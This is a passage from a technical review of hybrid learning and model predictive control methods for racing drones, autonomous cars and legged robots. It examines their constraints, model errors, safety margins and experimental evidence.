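Romero and colleagues write that placing the solver last ensures commands that are feasible for the drone and respect the system's constraints. This is true for the rotors, because the solver won't plan a thrust outside the rotor limits in its model, whatever coefficients the network outputs. The plain network has to learn those limits, and its thrust commands reached them less consistently.

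But the solver "supports control input constraints but not state constraints", according to the same paper. This means it can limit what the drone commands, such as thrust, but not where the drone is or how it moves, so it cannot require the drone to stay half a metre from a gate's frame. A plan to fly into the frame satisfies every constraint if it stays within the thrust limits. Only the coefficients discourage such a plan, and the network learned them from a penalty of 10 points. Avoiding collisions is therefore as much a learned behaviour in the hybrid as in the plain network.

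Adding the gates to the solver as constraints would not be enough, because the plan covers only 40 milliseconds. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 30 m/s², it moves 2.4 cm in that time, so by the time the frame came within the plan, no solution would avoid it. Moving half a metre aside takes 0.18 s, even ignoring the time the drone needs to tilt, and would require a horizon of about ten steps.

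Later versions of the method keep some of this limitation. *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (2026) adds a stability condition, but as a penalty during training. Its simulated drone has to fly around three cylinders, yet its solver's only constraints are bounds on the state and inputs.

### Hybrids that add collision constraints

*AC-SMPC* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts collision avoidance inside the differentiable solver for robots driving through narrow spaces. It treats the robot and each obstacle as polygons. For every step of the plan, the software finds a straight line between the robot and each obstacle, and the solver must keep all the robot's corners on the robot's side of that line by a set margin. The average journey took 9.44 s with a learned cost function, compared with 12.28 s for MPC with a fixed one.

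Because several constraints may conflict, the solver can break them by a bounded amount, called slack, which adds a penalty to the cost function. The limits on the motors stay strict. The planned positions still clear the obstacle if the permitted slack is smaller than the safety margin; otherwise, the plan may include contact. The method also assumes that the robot knows how the obstacles will move during the plan, which is a strong assumption for people or other vehicles.

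A hybrid for cars uses learning to choose between manoeuvres. Fast MPC approximates the curved constraints of traffic with straight ones that are accurate only near a reference trajectory, normally the previous plan. If that plan was to brake behind a lorry, the solver keeps refining the braking and may never reach a plan that overtakes. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) instead uses an RL policy to supply the reference trajectory. MPC then searches near that trajectory for the best plan, which may differ from it.

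Fischer and colleagues trained the policy with safe reinforcement learning (RL), which keeps safety separate from the reward. A safety index rises as another car gets closer or approaches faster, and the policy incurs a safety cost when the index is unsafe and not falling. Training minimises the average of −v(s) + λ(s)v_c(s), where v is the expected reward, v_c is the expected safety cost beyond what is allowed, and λ is a learned weight that grows in dangerous states. They did not prove that the index keeps the car within the safe set.

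They ran 1,000 simulated episodes for each method on a three-lane motorway and counted collisions and departures from the road as failures. In light traffic, MPC failed in 62.5% of episodes, safe RL in 30.8% and the combination in 21.5%. In dense traffic, the figures were 78.8%, 54.0% and 35.3%. The combination was the safest, but it still failed often even though its solver included collision constraints. One likely reason is that the constraints had slack, so the solver could relax them when it found no other solution. Another is that the linear approximations can be wrong away from the reference. The other cars never changed lanes, so real traffic would be harder.

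Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee*, check the finished plan instead. Their planner, DCRPO, flies a drone through a moving, rotating gate. An RL policy chooses when the drone should cross the gate and in what state, and MPC plans the next five seconds with a cost that is strongest around the crossing time. This MPC, too, limits only the inputs. A separate calculation finds the reachable set around the planned path under noise and tests whether that set touches an obstacle. A second network estimates how uncertain the states are. During training, a plan that fails the test ends the episode and earns a penalty.

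In simulation, DCRPO avoided collisions in all test flights at the two lower noise levels and in 99.6% at the highest. It reached its goal in 96.6% of flights. With 500 flights at each level, even a level with no collisions could still have a true collision rate of about 0.6%. A more serious weakness is that the check assumes random, normally distributed errors that average zero, and the simulator generated exactly that kind of error. MonoRace's faulty accelerometer readings were very different. The published algorithm also specifies no substitute command for a plan that fails the check, which a safety filter would need in flight.

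### Letting the network set constraints

Most hybrids let the network change only the cost function, because a badly chosen constraint can leave the solver with no solution. Richter, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping*. At each step, their method converts the network's output into a target that the machine can reach from its present state without breaking a limit.

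In one dimension, suppose the network outputs a number from −1 to 1 and the reachable targets run from 2 to 6. The method picks a point inside the range, say 3, to correspond to 0. An output of 0.5 is halfway from 0 to 1, so it becomes 4.5, halfway from 3 to 6. An output of −0.5 becomes 2.5. The outputs therefore cover all the reachable targets and nothing outside them. In more dimensions, the method does the same along a ray from the inner point to the edge of the reachable set.

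This guarantees a solution at the current step, but not at the next one. To guarantee that too, the plan must also end in a set of states from which the machine can always continue within its limits. Richter and colleagues included such a set for each of the eight joints of a table-tennis robot, which keeps the planned positions, speeds and accelerations within bounds. The whole calculation took 25 microseconds per joint on average.

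Even here, the system relies on the learned policy to avoid the table. The method needs a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The free space around an obstacle is not convex, because a straight line between two safe points on either side of a pole can pass through the pole.

### The price of solving a problem at every step

The plain network trained in 21 minutes and needed 0.5 milliseconds per command. With a two-step horizon, the Zurich hybrid trained in 11.5 hours and needed 13.5 milliseconds per command, within the 20 available. A five-step horizon needed 37.5 milliseconds and a ten-step horizon about 70, so the original software was too slow for the longer plans that collision constraints would need at racing speed.

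Much of that time was overhead, because the software started many tiny calculations on the graphics processor (GPU) one after another, and starting them could take longer than running them. Buo, Cammarota and colleagues (2026), in *CA-AC-MPC*, kept the same mathematics but merged the work into three larger operations per iteration. On their computer, training with a two-step horizon fell from 2 hours 15 minutes to about 27 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for a plain network. The time per command fell from 11.6 to 1.26 milliseconds, and a ten-step plan took about 3 milliseconds.

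Even with faster computation, training failed to converge with a ten-step horizon, where the network has to set consistent costs for 140 variables. With five steps, the hybrid completed a lap of a simulated split-S track in 4.98 s, against 5.32 s for the plain network. Buo and colleagues could not compare lap times with the original hybrid, because its public code leaked memory and did not train reliably even after they repaired it. They ran everything on a desktop computer and flew no real drone. Their solver still handles limits on the state only through penalties.

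Zhang, Schwan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU*, built a solver that handles constraints on both states and inputs. At an exact optimum, either the distance to a limit is zero or the limit has no influence on the plan, so the product of the two is zero. To keep gradients from vanishing or jumping when a plan meets a limit, their solver sets this product to a small positive number instead. The limit's influence then grows smoothly as the plan approaches it, so the network can learn from plans near the limit. During training, they also replaced strict constraints with penalties so that a half-trained network could not leave the solver without a solution. They trained a racing policy in seven minutes, 46 times faster than with PPO.

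They tested a policy trained with domain randomisation on a full-size Lexus, on a closed course with a puddle at the entry or exit of a corner. The policy completed all four trials and crossed the puddle 12 times. MPC without the learned cost approached the puddle at similar speeds and spun out in all four trials. If the two were equally reliable, a split this complete would occur at most 3% of the time, so the learned cost very probably helped. But four successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate of little more than 50%.

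## Vehicles that plan with a neural model of their own motion

Actor-critic MPC learns its cost function but keeps a hand-written model of the drone. In other planners, engineers specify the goals and limits, and MPC predicts the vehicle's motion with a neural dynamics model. This suits vehicles whose physics is hard to write as equations, such as a car sliding on loose dirt. But a limit such as "stay a metre from the wall" then applies to the predicted positions, so the real vehicle keeps its distance only if the predictions are accurate enough.

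### Planning by weighted average

*Information Theoretic MPC for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, Wagener and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, in which AutoRally, a one-fifth-scale rally car, drove round a dirt track about 3 m wide. The model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on about 30 minutes of human driving that included zigzags, hard braking and deliberate slides. The network predicted the car's accelerations from its current motion and the steering and throttle commands. Ordinary geometry then gave the new position, so the network did not have to learn to predict it.

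The planner uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which only needs to run the model forwards. At each control step, the computer does the following:

1. It takes the unused part of its last plan and makes many copies, adding different random noise ε to the commands in each copy.
2. It runs each copy k through the network from the car's present state and adds up the cost S_k.
3. It gives each copy the weight w_k = exp(−(S_k − S_min)/λ) / η, where S_min is the lowest cost and η makes the weights add up to 1.
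4. It changes each command u_t in the plan by the weighted average of the noise, Σ w_k ε_{t,k}.
5. It applies the first command and starts again.

Suppose λ is 2 and three copies have costs of 10, 12 and 20. The exponentials are 1, 0.37 and 0.007, so the weights are about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005. If the noise changed the first steering command by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the plan's first steering command changes by about +0.12. A smaller λ would put nearly all the weight on the copy with the lowest cost.

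AutoRally repeated this 40 times a second with 1,200 copies, each covering 2.5 s, which required 4.8 million network predictions a second. The cost function penalized driving at the wrong speed, leaving the middle of the track and sliding too much, and a crash anywhere in the plan added 100,000 points. MPPI penalizes crashes heavily but does not forbid them, so if all 1,200 copies crash, the car still follows their weighted average.

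If half the good plans pass a post on the left and half on the right, averaging them may produce a plan that hits the post. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that averaging may be inadequate in such cases, but they saw no sign of a problem in their experiments.

The car drove 45 laps with the desired speed set to 9 m/s. Retraining the network on the new laps did not noticeably improve the car's driving. The team then raised the desired speed in stages, and at 13 m/s the car completed only two of its three runs.

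### More than 1,700 laps

Three runs are little evidence of reliability. In a much longer study, *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017) compared the network with a model made of 25 fixed functions, most of them taken from the standard equations for a car's motion. They fitted both models to the same kind of 30-minute dataset. On data held back from training, the network's mean squared error was 1.39, against 2.07 for the physics-based model. With MPPI, the shares of successful laps were as follows.

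| Target speed and direction | Neural model | Physics-based model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s, both directions | 100% | 100% |
| 8.5 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | 89.1% |
| 8.5 m/s, clockwise | 100% | 89.0% |
| 11 m/s, counter-clockwise | 100% | under 50% |
| 11 m/s, clockwise | 76% | under 50% |

In all of the neural model's clockwise failures, the network predicted that the car would turn too sharply, but the car turned too little and ran wide. Williams and colleagues suggest that the human driver had reacted slightly differently in the two directions, so the data described counter-clockwise driving better. The data contained equal time in each direction, so a simple check of its coverage would not have revealed the problem.

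A perfect score over a hundred laps is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%. The team also excluded laps that failed for reasons outside the controller, and reported that state-estimation errors after the car lost its GPS signal were much more common than controller failures. Excluding those laps is fair when comparing controllers, but it means the 100% scores don't measure the reliability of the whole car.

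The team also had to change the cost function for the real track. The penalty for leaving the track was initially 10,000 points at any time in the plan, which worked in simulation with a perfect model. On the real car, a strong bump could push almost every sampled plan off the track, leaving few useful samples to average. The team therefore multiplied the penalty by 0.9 for every step into the future, so that 10,000 points shrink to about 2 after 80 steps, or two seconds. The planner still strongly avoids leaving the track in the next few steps but gives little weight to leaving it at the end of the plan.

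### A network that corrects the physics

*Real-time Neural MPC* (Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022) models a quadrotor as f = f_F + f_D, where f_F is the standard equation for a rigid body with four rotors and f_D is a residual learned by a neural network. The researchers trained the network to reproduce the difference between recorded flights and what f_F predicted at each step. For the real drone, they used an open dataset of 1.8 million points.

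Their solver improves a single plan using the model's derivatives, so it normally has to evaluate the network and its derivatives several times for each step of the plan. To save time, they evaluate the network around the current plan (x̄, ū) and give the solver a straight-line approximation:

f_D(x, u) ≈ f_D(x̄, ū) + J · (x − x̄, u − ū)

where J contains the derivatives. The error of this approximation grows with the square of the distance from the current plan, which is small when the steps are short. On the drone's onboard processor, a network with five layers of 128 units could then run at 102 plans a second, compared with 6 when the solver handled the whole network itself.

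The team flew each controller five times on each path and measured its average distance from the path.

| Model inside MPC | Circle, up to 10 m/s | Figure of eight, up to 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Physics only | 321 mm | 359 mm |
| Physics and Gaussian process | 66 mm | 260 mm |
| Physics and network, direct | crash | crash |
| Physics and network, approximated | 59 mm | 117 mm |

Both versions used the same type and size of network. The direct version crashed because it took too long to compute its commands, so testing prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the danger.

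A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, did almost as well as the network on the circle but much worse on the figure of eight. The comparison is not quite equal, because the Gaussian process used only the drone's velocity and corrected only its linear acceleration, while the network used the full state and the commands and also corrected the drone's rotation. An external tracking system supplied the drone's position in all these flights, and the only constraints were on the motors.

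If the network in a residual model outputs zero, the planner still has a usable physics model. But the network may not output zero in an unfamiliar situation, so a designer who wants to rely on the physics there has to limit the size of the correction or switch it off.

### Learning the error while moving

A fixed network cannot adjust when a robot picks up a heavy load. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025), in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, let a four-legged robot's planner learn its model error as it walks. Their physics model treats the robot as one rigid body pushed by its feet. An unknown force and torque, h, represents everything else. After each step, the computer calculates h from the difference between the predicted and actual motion, then adjusts the estimate

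ĥ(z) = (1/M) Σ Φ(z, θ_i) α_i

where z describes the robot's motion and the forces at its feet. The M = 50 functions Φ are chosen at random beforehand and stay fixed, so only the weights α_i change. This makes the update cheap enough to run 200 times a second.

The method guarantees a bound on regret, its total performance loss compared with a controller that knows h in advance. Over T steps, regret grows no faster than T^{3/4}, so average regret per step shrinks at least as fast as T^{−1/4}. Halving the bound on the average takes 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes that the 50 functions can represent h exactly, that the estimated system is stable and that there is no other noise. Noise of a steady size adds a term proportional to T to the bound, so average regret need not shrink to zero. Even without noise, the guarantee bounds only total regret, so a brief, dangerous stumble is still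 possible.

All the tests were in simulation. Tracking error was up to 67% lower than with the uncorrected model, and the robot walked on flat ground with an 8 kg payload that made ordinary MPC fail. On rough ground, it could fail when the added force exceeded the weight of about 4 kg. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to sudden changes in footholds and unexpected contacts, which the learner can detect only after they happen.

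Adaptation has also worked on a real drone. Altawaitan and Atanasov (2026), in *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control*, trained a fully neural model on simulated flights, then attached a payload that raised a quadrotor's mass by 35%. Adaptation changed only 100 numbers, about 1% of the network's weights, and reduced the drone's average position error from 13.6 to 10.7 cm on a figure of eight and from 13.4 to 9.9 cm on a circle.

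The adapted drone took about seven seconds to reach its intended height. Such a delay matters because a planner still using the old mass would command too little thrust to hover. The heavier drone would accelerate downwards at 9.81 × (1 − 1/1.35) ≈ 2.5 m/s², sinking 32 cm in half a second. The real drone did better, partly because a separate fast controller corrected its motion. Before the payload test, the model's average position error after half a second was only 6 cm, but that was in simulated flights without the payload.

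A drone can also use an improving model to fly faster. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) used a physics model with a residual learned in flight to train a policy, rather than for model predictive control (MPC). The drone's peak speed rose from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 s of flight. Better predictions do not necessarily leave a larger safety margin if the machine uses them to go faster.

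### Snow and racetracks

The same steering command moves an off-road car differently on ice, flat dirt and a downhill slope, and a model that receives only the car's speed and steering angle can't distinguish these cases. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (Nye, Triest and colleagues, 2026) adds a map of the terrain's height and appearance to the model's inputs. As the network predicts the car's path, it looks up the terrain under each predicted wheel position and uses it to correct the next prediction.

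The network's training data covered 2.2 hours of driving in spring, summer and autumn, and its test data covered another 2.1 hours, a third of it in deep snow and ice. The network predicted 5 s ahead, and its squared error on the snow was 17.1% below that of the best alternative, which is a reduction of only about 9% in metres. In real driving, on courses that included speeds above 10 m/s, the car's largest deviation from its path fell by 25.3%.

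Nye and colleagues also warn that average error over a large dataset mostly reflects easy driving. To find harder cases, they grouped moments when the car started in a similar way and received similar commands, then selected the groups within which the car's paths differed most. This is a better test for a planner than average error, though it can find only difficulties that occur in the data.

The fastest real car in this group is a full-size autonomous racer that reached 256 km/h. In *Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence*, Shan, Lou and colleagues (2026) modeled its motion by combining a physics model with a residual network. The combined model's typical errors were 1.5 m/s² in forward acceleration and 2.0 m/s² in sideways acceleration, but only 0.2 m/s in forward speed and 0.1 m/s in sideways speed. They also report that the car succeeded in 88.3% of its simulated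 encounters with opponents.

### How a small error becomes a metre

If a model's predicted acceleration is wrong by a constant ε, then after time t the predicted speed is wrong by εt and the predicted position by ½εt². With ε = 0.5 m/s² and t = 2 s, the position error is ½ × 0.5 × 2² = 1 m. A car that plans to pass 80 cm from a post at that moment may therefore hit it. To allow for this error, the plan must keep the edge of the car at least 1 m from the post.

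The error after one control step of 0.025 s is less than a fifth of a millimetre. AutoRally's network was trained on such single-step errors, which are a poor guide to the error over a whole manoeuvre, as the slippery-road example showed. Altawaitan and Atanasov instead trained their network on predictions over several steps, which penalizes errors that build up.

Errors that keep changing direction partly cancel. If the acceleration error had a typical size of 0.5 m/s² but took a new, independent value every tenth of a second, the typical position error after 2 s would be about 26 cm. A constant acceleration error of 1.5 m/s² would make the speed wrong by 3 m/s after 2 s, so the race car's small speed errors suggest that much of its acceleration error keeps changing direction. AutoRally's clockwise error was more dangerous because it pushed the predictions the same way in every corner.

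Errors can also feed on themselves, because the network predicts each step from its own previous prediction. If each step adds an error of at most δ and can stretch an existing error by at most a factor L, the error after N steps is at most

δ(L^N − 1)/(L − 1)

for L above 1. With L = 1.05 and 100 steps, this is about 2,600δ, compared with 100δ if errors merely add up. Each new plan starts again from a fresh state estimate, though the correction may still come too late.

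### An optimiser that finds the model's mistakes

A planner chooses the plan with the best predicted result, so its model may be much less accurate on the chosen plan than on average. Suppose a car takes a corner with a radius of 20 m on a surface that allows 6 m/s² of sideways acceleration. Its highest possible speed is √(6 × 20) ≈ 11 m/s. If the network wrongly predicts 8 m/s², a planner that minimizes travel time will choose about 12.6 m/s, and the car will run wide. If the network wrongly predicts 4 m/s², the car will go more slowly than it could. Both errors are 2 m/s², but only the overestimate causes a crash, and overestimating grip also makes the planner more likely to choose a plan that is too fast.

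The plan that a model scores best tends to look better than it is, even when the model's errors are purely random. Suppose 1,200 plans are equally good, and the model's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The plan with the best score will look, on average, more than 30 points better than it is. Errors for real plans are correlated because similar plans pass through similar states, but the bias is in the same direction.

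*Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) describes how MPPI, when used off road, may select actions that look optimal in the model but are unsafe in reality. MPPI's averaging offers some protection. According to *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Q-Learning* (2020), averaging and replanning both keep the planner from committing too strongly to its current estimate of the cost. Neither helps when all the plans with low estimated cost rely on the same mistake, such as overestimating grip in a corner.

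Engineers can record the planner's own driving and retrain the model on it, as the AutoRally team did. This corrects errors in the model that the planner has already exploited, but it may create new ones elsewhere.

### Margins and the assumptions behind them

Planners can also avoid plans whose predictions are uncertain. One way to estimate this uncertainty is with an ensemble, a set of networks trained from different starting weights or on different parts of the data. Where the networks disagree, the planner can add a penalty or use the most dangerous prediction. This method is simple and often useful, but guarantees nothing by itself. Five networks trained only on dry roads may all make the same wrong prediction on ice, and the planner would then treat that prediction as certain.

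A Gaussian process calculates its uncertainty from the distance to its data. With a single measurement at distance d and an initial variance of 1, a common version gives the variance

σ² = 1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)/(1 + σ_n²)

where σ_n² is the variance of the measurement noise. The length ℓ says how quickly the unknown function can change. With noise of 0.01 and d = ℓ, the standard deviation σ is 0.80. If the designer makes ℓ three times as long, σ at the same point falls to 0.34, though nobody has collected any more data. If the real function changes quickly, the smaller figure is overconfident.

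MPC can turn this uncertainty into a probabilistic constraint, such as keeping the car on the road with 95% probability. Schoellig and colleagues list the assumptions as a suitable prior model and independent, normally distributed noise. The 95% can apply to each step or to the whole plan. If it applies to each of 20 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of staying on the road throughout is only 36%.

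Gaussian processes also slow down as they use more data. In simulations by Salzmann and colleagues, raising the number of reference points from 20 to 100 increased the time per plan from 2.9 to 7.2 milliseconds. *MAP2* (2026) avoids part of this slowdown on a racing car by using a sparse Gaussian process to correct a steering table rather than correcting a model inside MPC.

Constraint tightening gives the strongest guarantee. The designer assumes a maximum model error and shrinks the permitted space by the largest deviation it could cause. If the estimated position may also be wrong by δ_p and the speed by δ_v, the margin at time t is

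m(t) = δ_p + δ_v t + ½εt²

With δ_p = 0.1 m, δ_v = 0.2 m/s and ε = 0.5 m/s², the margin is 0.55 m after 1 s and 1.5 m after 2 s. A car 2 m wide could not plan to pass through a 4 m gap two seconds ahead, because it has only 1 m to spare on each side. It may be able to pass once it is closer and the margin is smaller, but until then it must keep enough room to stop. More advanced methods reduce the margin by allowing for the steering corrections the car will make on the way.

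If every error stays within its assumed limit, a plan that satisfies the tightened constraints keeps the car within the real ones, even when the error is constant and in the worst direction. If the acceleration error is actually 0.8 m/s², the margin after 2 s should be 2.1 m, and a car that planned with 1.5 m may be 60 cm inside the obstacle. The optimiser can still report that the plan satisfies every constraint, because it checks the plan using the wrong error limit. A formal proof based on a neural model depends on the same kind of assumption.

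Finding a valid error limit is therefore the hardest part. The largest error in a test set is a valid limit only for the situations tested. For a neural network, Schoellig and colleagues describe error bounds based on how fast a function can change. For instance, if the error is 0.3 m/s² at a tested state and can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each extra m/s of speed, it is at most 0.5 m/s² when the car drives 2 m/s faster. This reasoning fails at the edge of a patch of ice, where the grip changes abruptly. It also fails if the model has no information about the surface, because a car with the same speed and steering angle can move quite differently on ice and on asphalt.

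Online adaptation can reduce the error after the surface changes, but it needs measurements from the new surface first. Until the model has adapted, the margin must cover the old model's error on the new surface.

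## Walking robots that combine reinforcement learning with predictive control

The forces on a walking robot change abruptly at every step, because each foot pushes on the ground for a fraction of a second and then swings free. RL copes with these changes better than MPC does, but a trained policy has no explicit limits on force or position, so several research groups have combined the two. Their designs differ mainly in whether the MPC solver or the trained policy determines the final motor command.

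### Why footsteps are hard to plan

Engineers write the motion of a legged robot as

M(q)q̈ + h(q, q̇) = J(q)ᵀF + Sᵀτ

Here q lists the position and orientation of the body and the angles of the joints, and the dots mark rates of change. M contains the masses and inertias, and h contains the effects of gravity and speed. The motors supply the torques τ, the ground supplies the forces F on the feet, and S and J convert these into forces and torques on each coordinate. The motors act only on the joints, so the robot can steer its body only by pushing against the ground.

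The ground pushes back only on a foot that touches it. For a foot at height d, a rigid-contact model requires

d ≥ 0, F_z ≥ 0, d · F_z = 0 and √(F_x² + F_y²) ≤ μF_z

The product condition means that either the height or the vertical force must be zero. The last condition keeps the foot from slipping on a surface with friction coefficient μ. Early simulators used springs and dampers instead. These let the feet sink into the floor unless the springs were very stiff, and stiff springs required tiny time steps (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*).

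A planner must also choose which feet touch the ground and when. A four-legged robot has 2⁴ = 16 possible contact patterns at any moment, so a plan of 30 time steps has 16³⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible sequences. Most are useless, but a solver still has to rule them out. Engineers usually avoid this problem by fixing the contact schedule in advance. Some solvers smooth the contact conditions instead, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists a real quadruped, KAIST HOUND, that trotted and reared up without a preset schedule.

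To run in real time, MPC usually also simplifies the robot's body, often to a single rigid block with weightless legs. Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) say in their review, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, that this simplification limits robustness on real terrain.

A fixed schedule is fragile. If a foot descends at 0.5 m/s towards ground that is 2 cm lower than the map shows, it lands 40 milliseconds late. If no other foot is supporting the robot, its body gains about 0.4 m/s of downward speed during that delay, while the MPC plans as if the leg were already carrying weight.

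Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no contact schedule. The simulator computes the contacts, the policy tries different movements, and training reinforces those that keep the robot upright. Penalties in the reward discourage the robot from slipping, overloading a motor or knocking its knees together, but they do not guarantee that it won't. The policy may also behave badly on terrain unlike what it was trained on.

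### A learned correction to the motor torques

*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee et al., 2025) adds a learned correction to a model predictive controller (MPC) for the MIT Humanoid, which weighs about 25 kg. The MPC solver plans joint positions, speeds and ground forces over 12 time steps. Its constraints keep a foot on the ground from sliding or exceeding the friction limit, and require a foot in the air to exert no force and follow a preset height curve. The feet alternate in a 0.8 s cycle.

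To save time, the model balances the forces on the body but leaves out the torque in each joint, so the solver cannot enforce torque limits. It also has no constraint to stop the legs colliding. A separate calculation turns the start of the plan into joint torques, τ_MPC. The robot then applies

τ = τ_MPC + λ[K_p(a + q̂ − q) − K_d q̇]

where q and q̇ are now the joint angles and speeds, q̂ is a default pose and a is the output of the learned policy. The term in brackets works like a damped spring that pulls each leg joint towards a position the policy chooses, with stiffness K_p and damping K_d. The factor λ, set to 0.1, keeps an untrained policy from knocking the robot over.

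The policy receives the robot's state, its place in the stepping cycle and the cost of the MPC's plan. Jeon and colleagues initially gave it the planned torques and states as well, but that version transferred less reliably to another simulator and to the robot.

The MPC and the policy both run at 100 Hz, in training and on the robot. Training used 2,048 simulated copies at once, which required solving thousands of MPC problems in parallel on a GPU. With 1,000 copies, one simulated time step took about half a second. A thousand rounds of PPO took three to four hours, compared with half an hour for plain RL.

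In simulation, the hybrid could follow forward speeds to within 0.25 m/s over a range 78% wider than with MPC alone. The ranges for sideways walking and turning grew by 12% and 9%. When the robot turned at 2.5 rad/s under MPC alone, its knees kept colliding. The hybrid avoided this by raising the body and changing the path of the swinging leg.

Plain RL covered a similar range of speeds, but its policy vibrated the ankles and glided across the floor instead of walking. Jeon and colleagues attribute this to errors in the simulator's contact physics. They gave both policies the same few rewards, none of them for a proper gait. The comparison therefore shows that MPC can replace much of the work of designing rewards, but not that the hybrid beats a well-tuned RL policy. The team did not try the gliding policy on the robot.

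After training only on a flat floor, the hybrid also crossed simulated rough ground and steps, where MPC alone soon fell. When the hybrid's feet caught on the steps, the team raised the MPC's swing height from 7.5 to 15 cm, and the policy adapted without retraining. These were demonstrations with no reported success rates.

Using the hybrid, the real robot walked forwards and sideways and turned. The team kept these trials modest to protect the machine and did not repeat the fast turns that made the knees collide. The paper reports no hardware trials on uneven ground and no count of falls, so the evidence for the hybrid's main advantages comes from simulation.

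### What happens to the constraints

The policy's correction is added after the solver runs, so the final torques may violate the solver's constraints. A 25 kg robot standing on one foot presses on the ground with about 245 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the foot can push sideways with up to about 122 N before it slips. If the MPC plans 100 N and the correction adds 40 N, the foot slips, even though the plan satisfied the friction limit.

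The corrections can be large. Jeon and colleagues measured the angle between the two sets of torques and found that, near the moments when the feet swap roles, the correction almost directly opposed the MPC's torques. The correction acted mainly at the ankles, and the robot began to land on its heel and push off from its toe, although the MPC had planned flat-footed steps. This probably helps when the ground is higher or lower than expected, but it also means that the MPC's plan at such moments shows an engineer a movement the robot will not make.

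The form of the correction offers some protection if the solver fails, because the policy's target does not depend on the planned joint positions, but the bad MPC torques would still be included in the sum. Jeon and colleagues suggest using spikes in the MPC's cost to shift control between the MPC and the policy, but they have not built this.

### Planned footholds and learned movements

In an earlier hybrid, a planner chose where to step and a neural network controlled the movement. Jenelten, He and colleagues (2023) described it in *DTC: Deep Tracking Control*, published in *Science Robotics* in 2024, and tested it on ANYmal, a four-legged robot. An optimiser uses a height map to plan footholds and body motion for a fixed trot. The network receives the footholds, the timing and the matching joint angles, and outputs target joint positions. Training rewards it for putting each foot in the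 planned place at the planned time.

The planner was too slow to run at every step of training, so it mostly replanned after each touchdown. Even so, training more than 4,000 simulated robots took two weeks. On the real robot, the planner ran as fast as it could. In simulation, raising its rate from 1 to 50 plans a second cut the failure rate by about 7 percentage points.

Most of the tests used the real robot. On flat ground, its feet landed on average 2.3 cm from their targets. It crossed a field of stepping stones 20 cm wide in all ten attempts, and four gaps of 60 cm in all four attempts. A policy trained by RL without the planner walked straight into a gap of only 10 cm and got stuck.

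The team hid a gap in a floor from the cameras, so the map was wrong and the planner could not help. In five trials each, two conventional model-based controllers fell in every time, while the hybrid recovered and walked on every time. If two controllers were equally reliable, such a complete split would occur less than 1% of the time, so the difference is very probably real. But five successes in five trials are also compatible with a true success rate of only 57%.

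The robot also stayed upright in all five trials on a course with a wet whiteboard, soft foam and a rolling cart. Jenelten and colleagues attribute this robustness to the policy's ability to ignore the map and the plan and rely on sensor readings from the robot's own joints and body. The policy learned to do this because the training simulator sometimes shifted the map. This means that nothing forces the policy to follow the planned footholds, even when they matter most.

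### A learned rhythm for the solver

In *RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion*, Patrizi, Rizzardo and colleagues (2026) use a learned policy to decide when each foot should leave the ground, and model predictive control (MPC) to work out the movement. Because the policy makes the combinatorial choice of when to lift each foot, it leaves the solver an ordinary planning problem with a known schedule.

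The policy outputs ten numbers, six for the desired motion of the body and one for each foot. If a foot's number is negative, the software inserts a swing of fixed length into the MPC's plan, unless the new swing would overlap with one already there. The software inserts the swing a few time steps ahead. Inserting it sooner would let the robot react faster but leave the solver less room to find a workable plan.

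On Centauro, a 120 kg robot with four legs and a humanoid upper body, the walking policy acts four times a second and the insertion delay is about 0.2 s. If the robot is pushed just after the policy acts, it may therefore wait 0.45 s for a new step. A body drifting at 0.5 m/s moves more than 20 cm in that time.

Patrizi and colleagues trained simulated robots, which learned irregular stepping patterns that changed with speed and direction. Twelve simulated days of training took about six hours, without domain randomisation. The team then ran policies trained for flat ground on the real Centauro robot, which both walked and rolled on its wheels. Centauro climbed stepped pyramids only in simulation, and the team has not systematically tested its resistance to strong pushes.

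The solver runs after the policy, so its limits still shape the final plan, but they are weaker than they appear. The solver turns inequality limits, including the friction limit, into penalties, and it has no limits on joint torque. On the real robot, the MPC also started each plan from the state its previous plan had predicted, instead of a measured state. If someone pushes the robot, the solver therefore checks constraints using a predicted state that doesn't account for the push. The policy receives sensor readings and can respond by changing the steps or the desired motion.

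Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar hybrid in *RL-augmented Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bipedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, but only in simulation. Their policy adjusts a two-legged robot's dynamics model, step timing and swing path. On stairs with 10 cm steps, the hybrid succeeded in 86% of 100 trials, compared with 1% for MPC and 15% for RL. On very slippery ground, with friction coefficients as low as 0.05, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 5% for MPC.

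Kamohara and colleagues argue that this arrangement is safer than adding corrections afterwards because it preserves the solver's constraints. But their results suggest that the constraints contributed little to the improvement on stairs. Adjusting only the swing path, which a formula computes outside the solver, raised success to 74%, while adjusting only the dynamics model and the timing gave 2% success.

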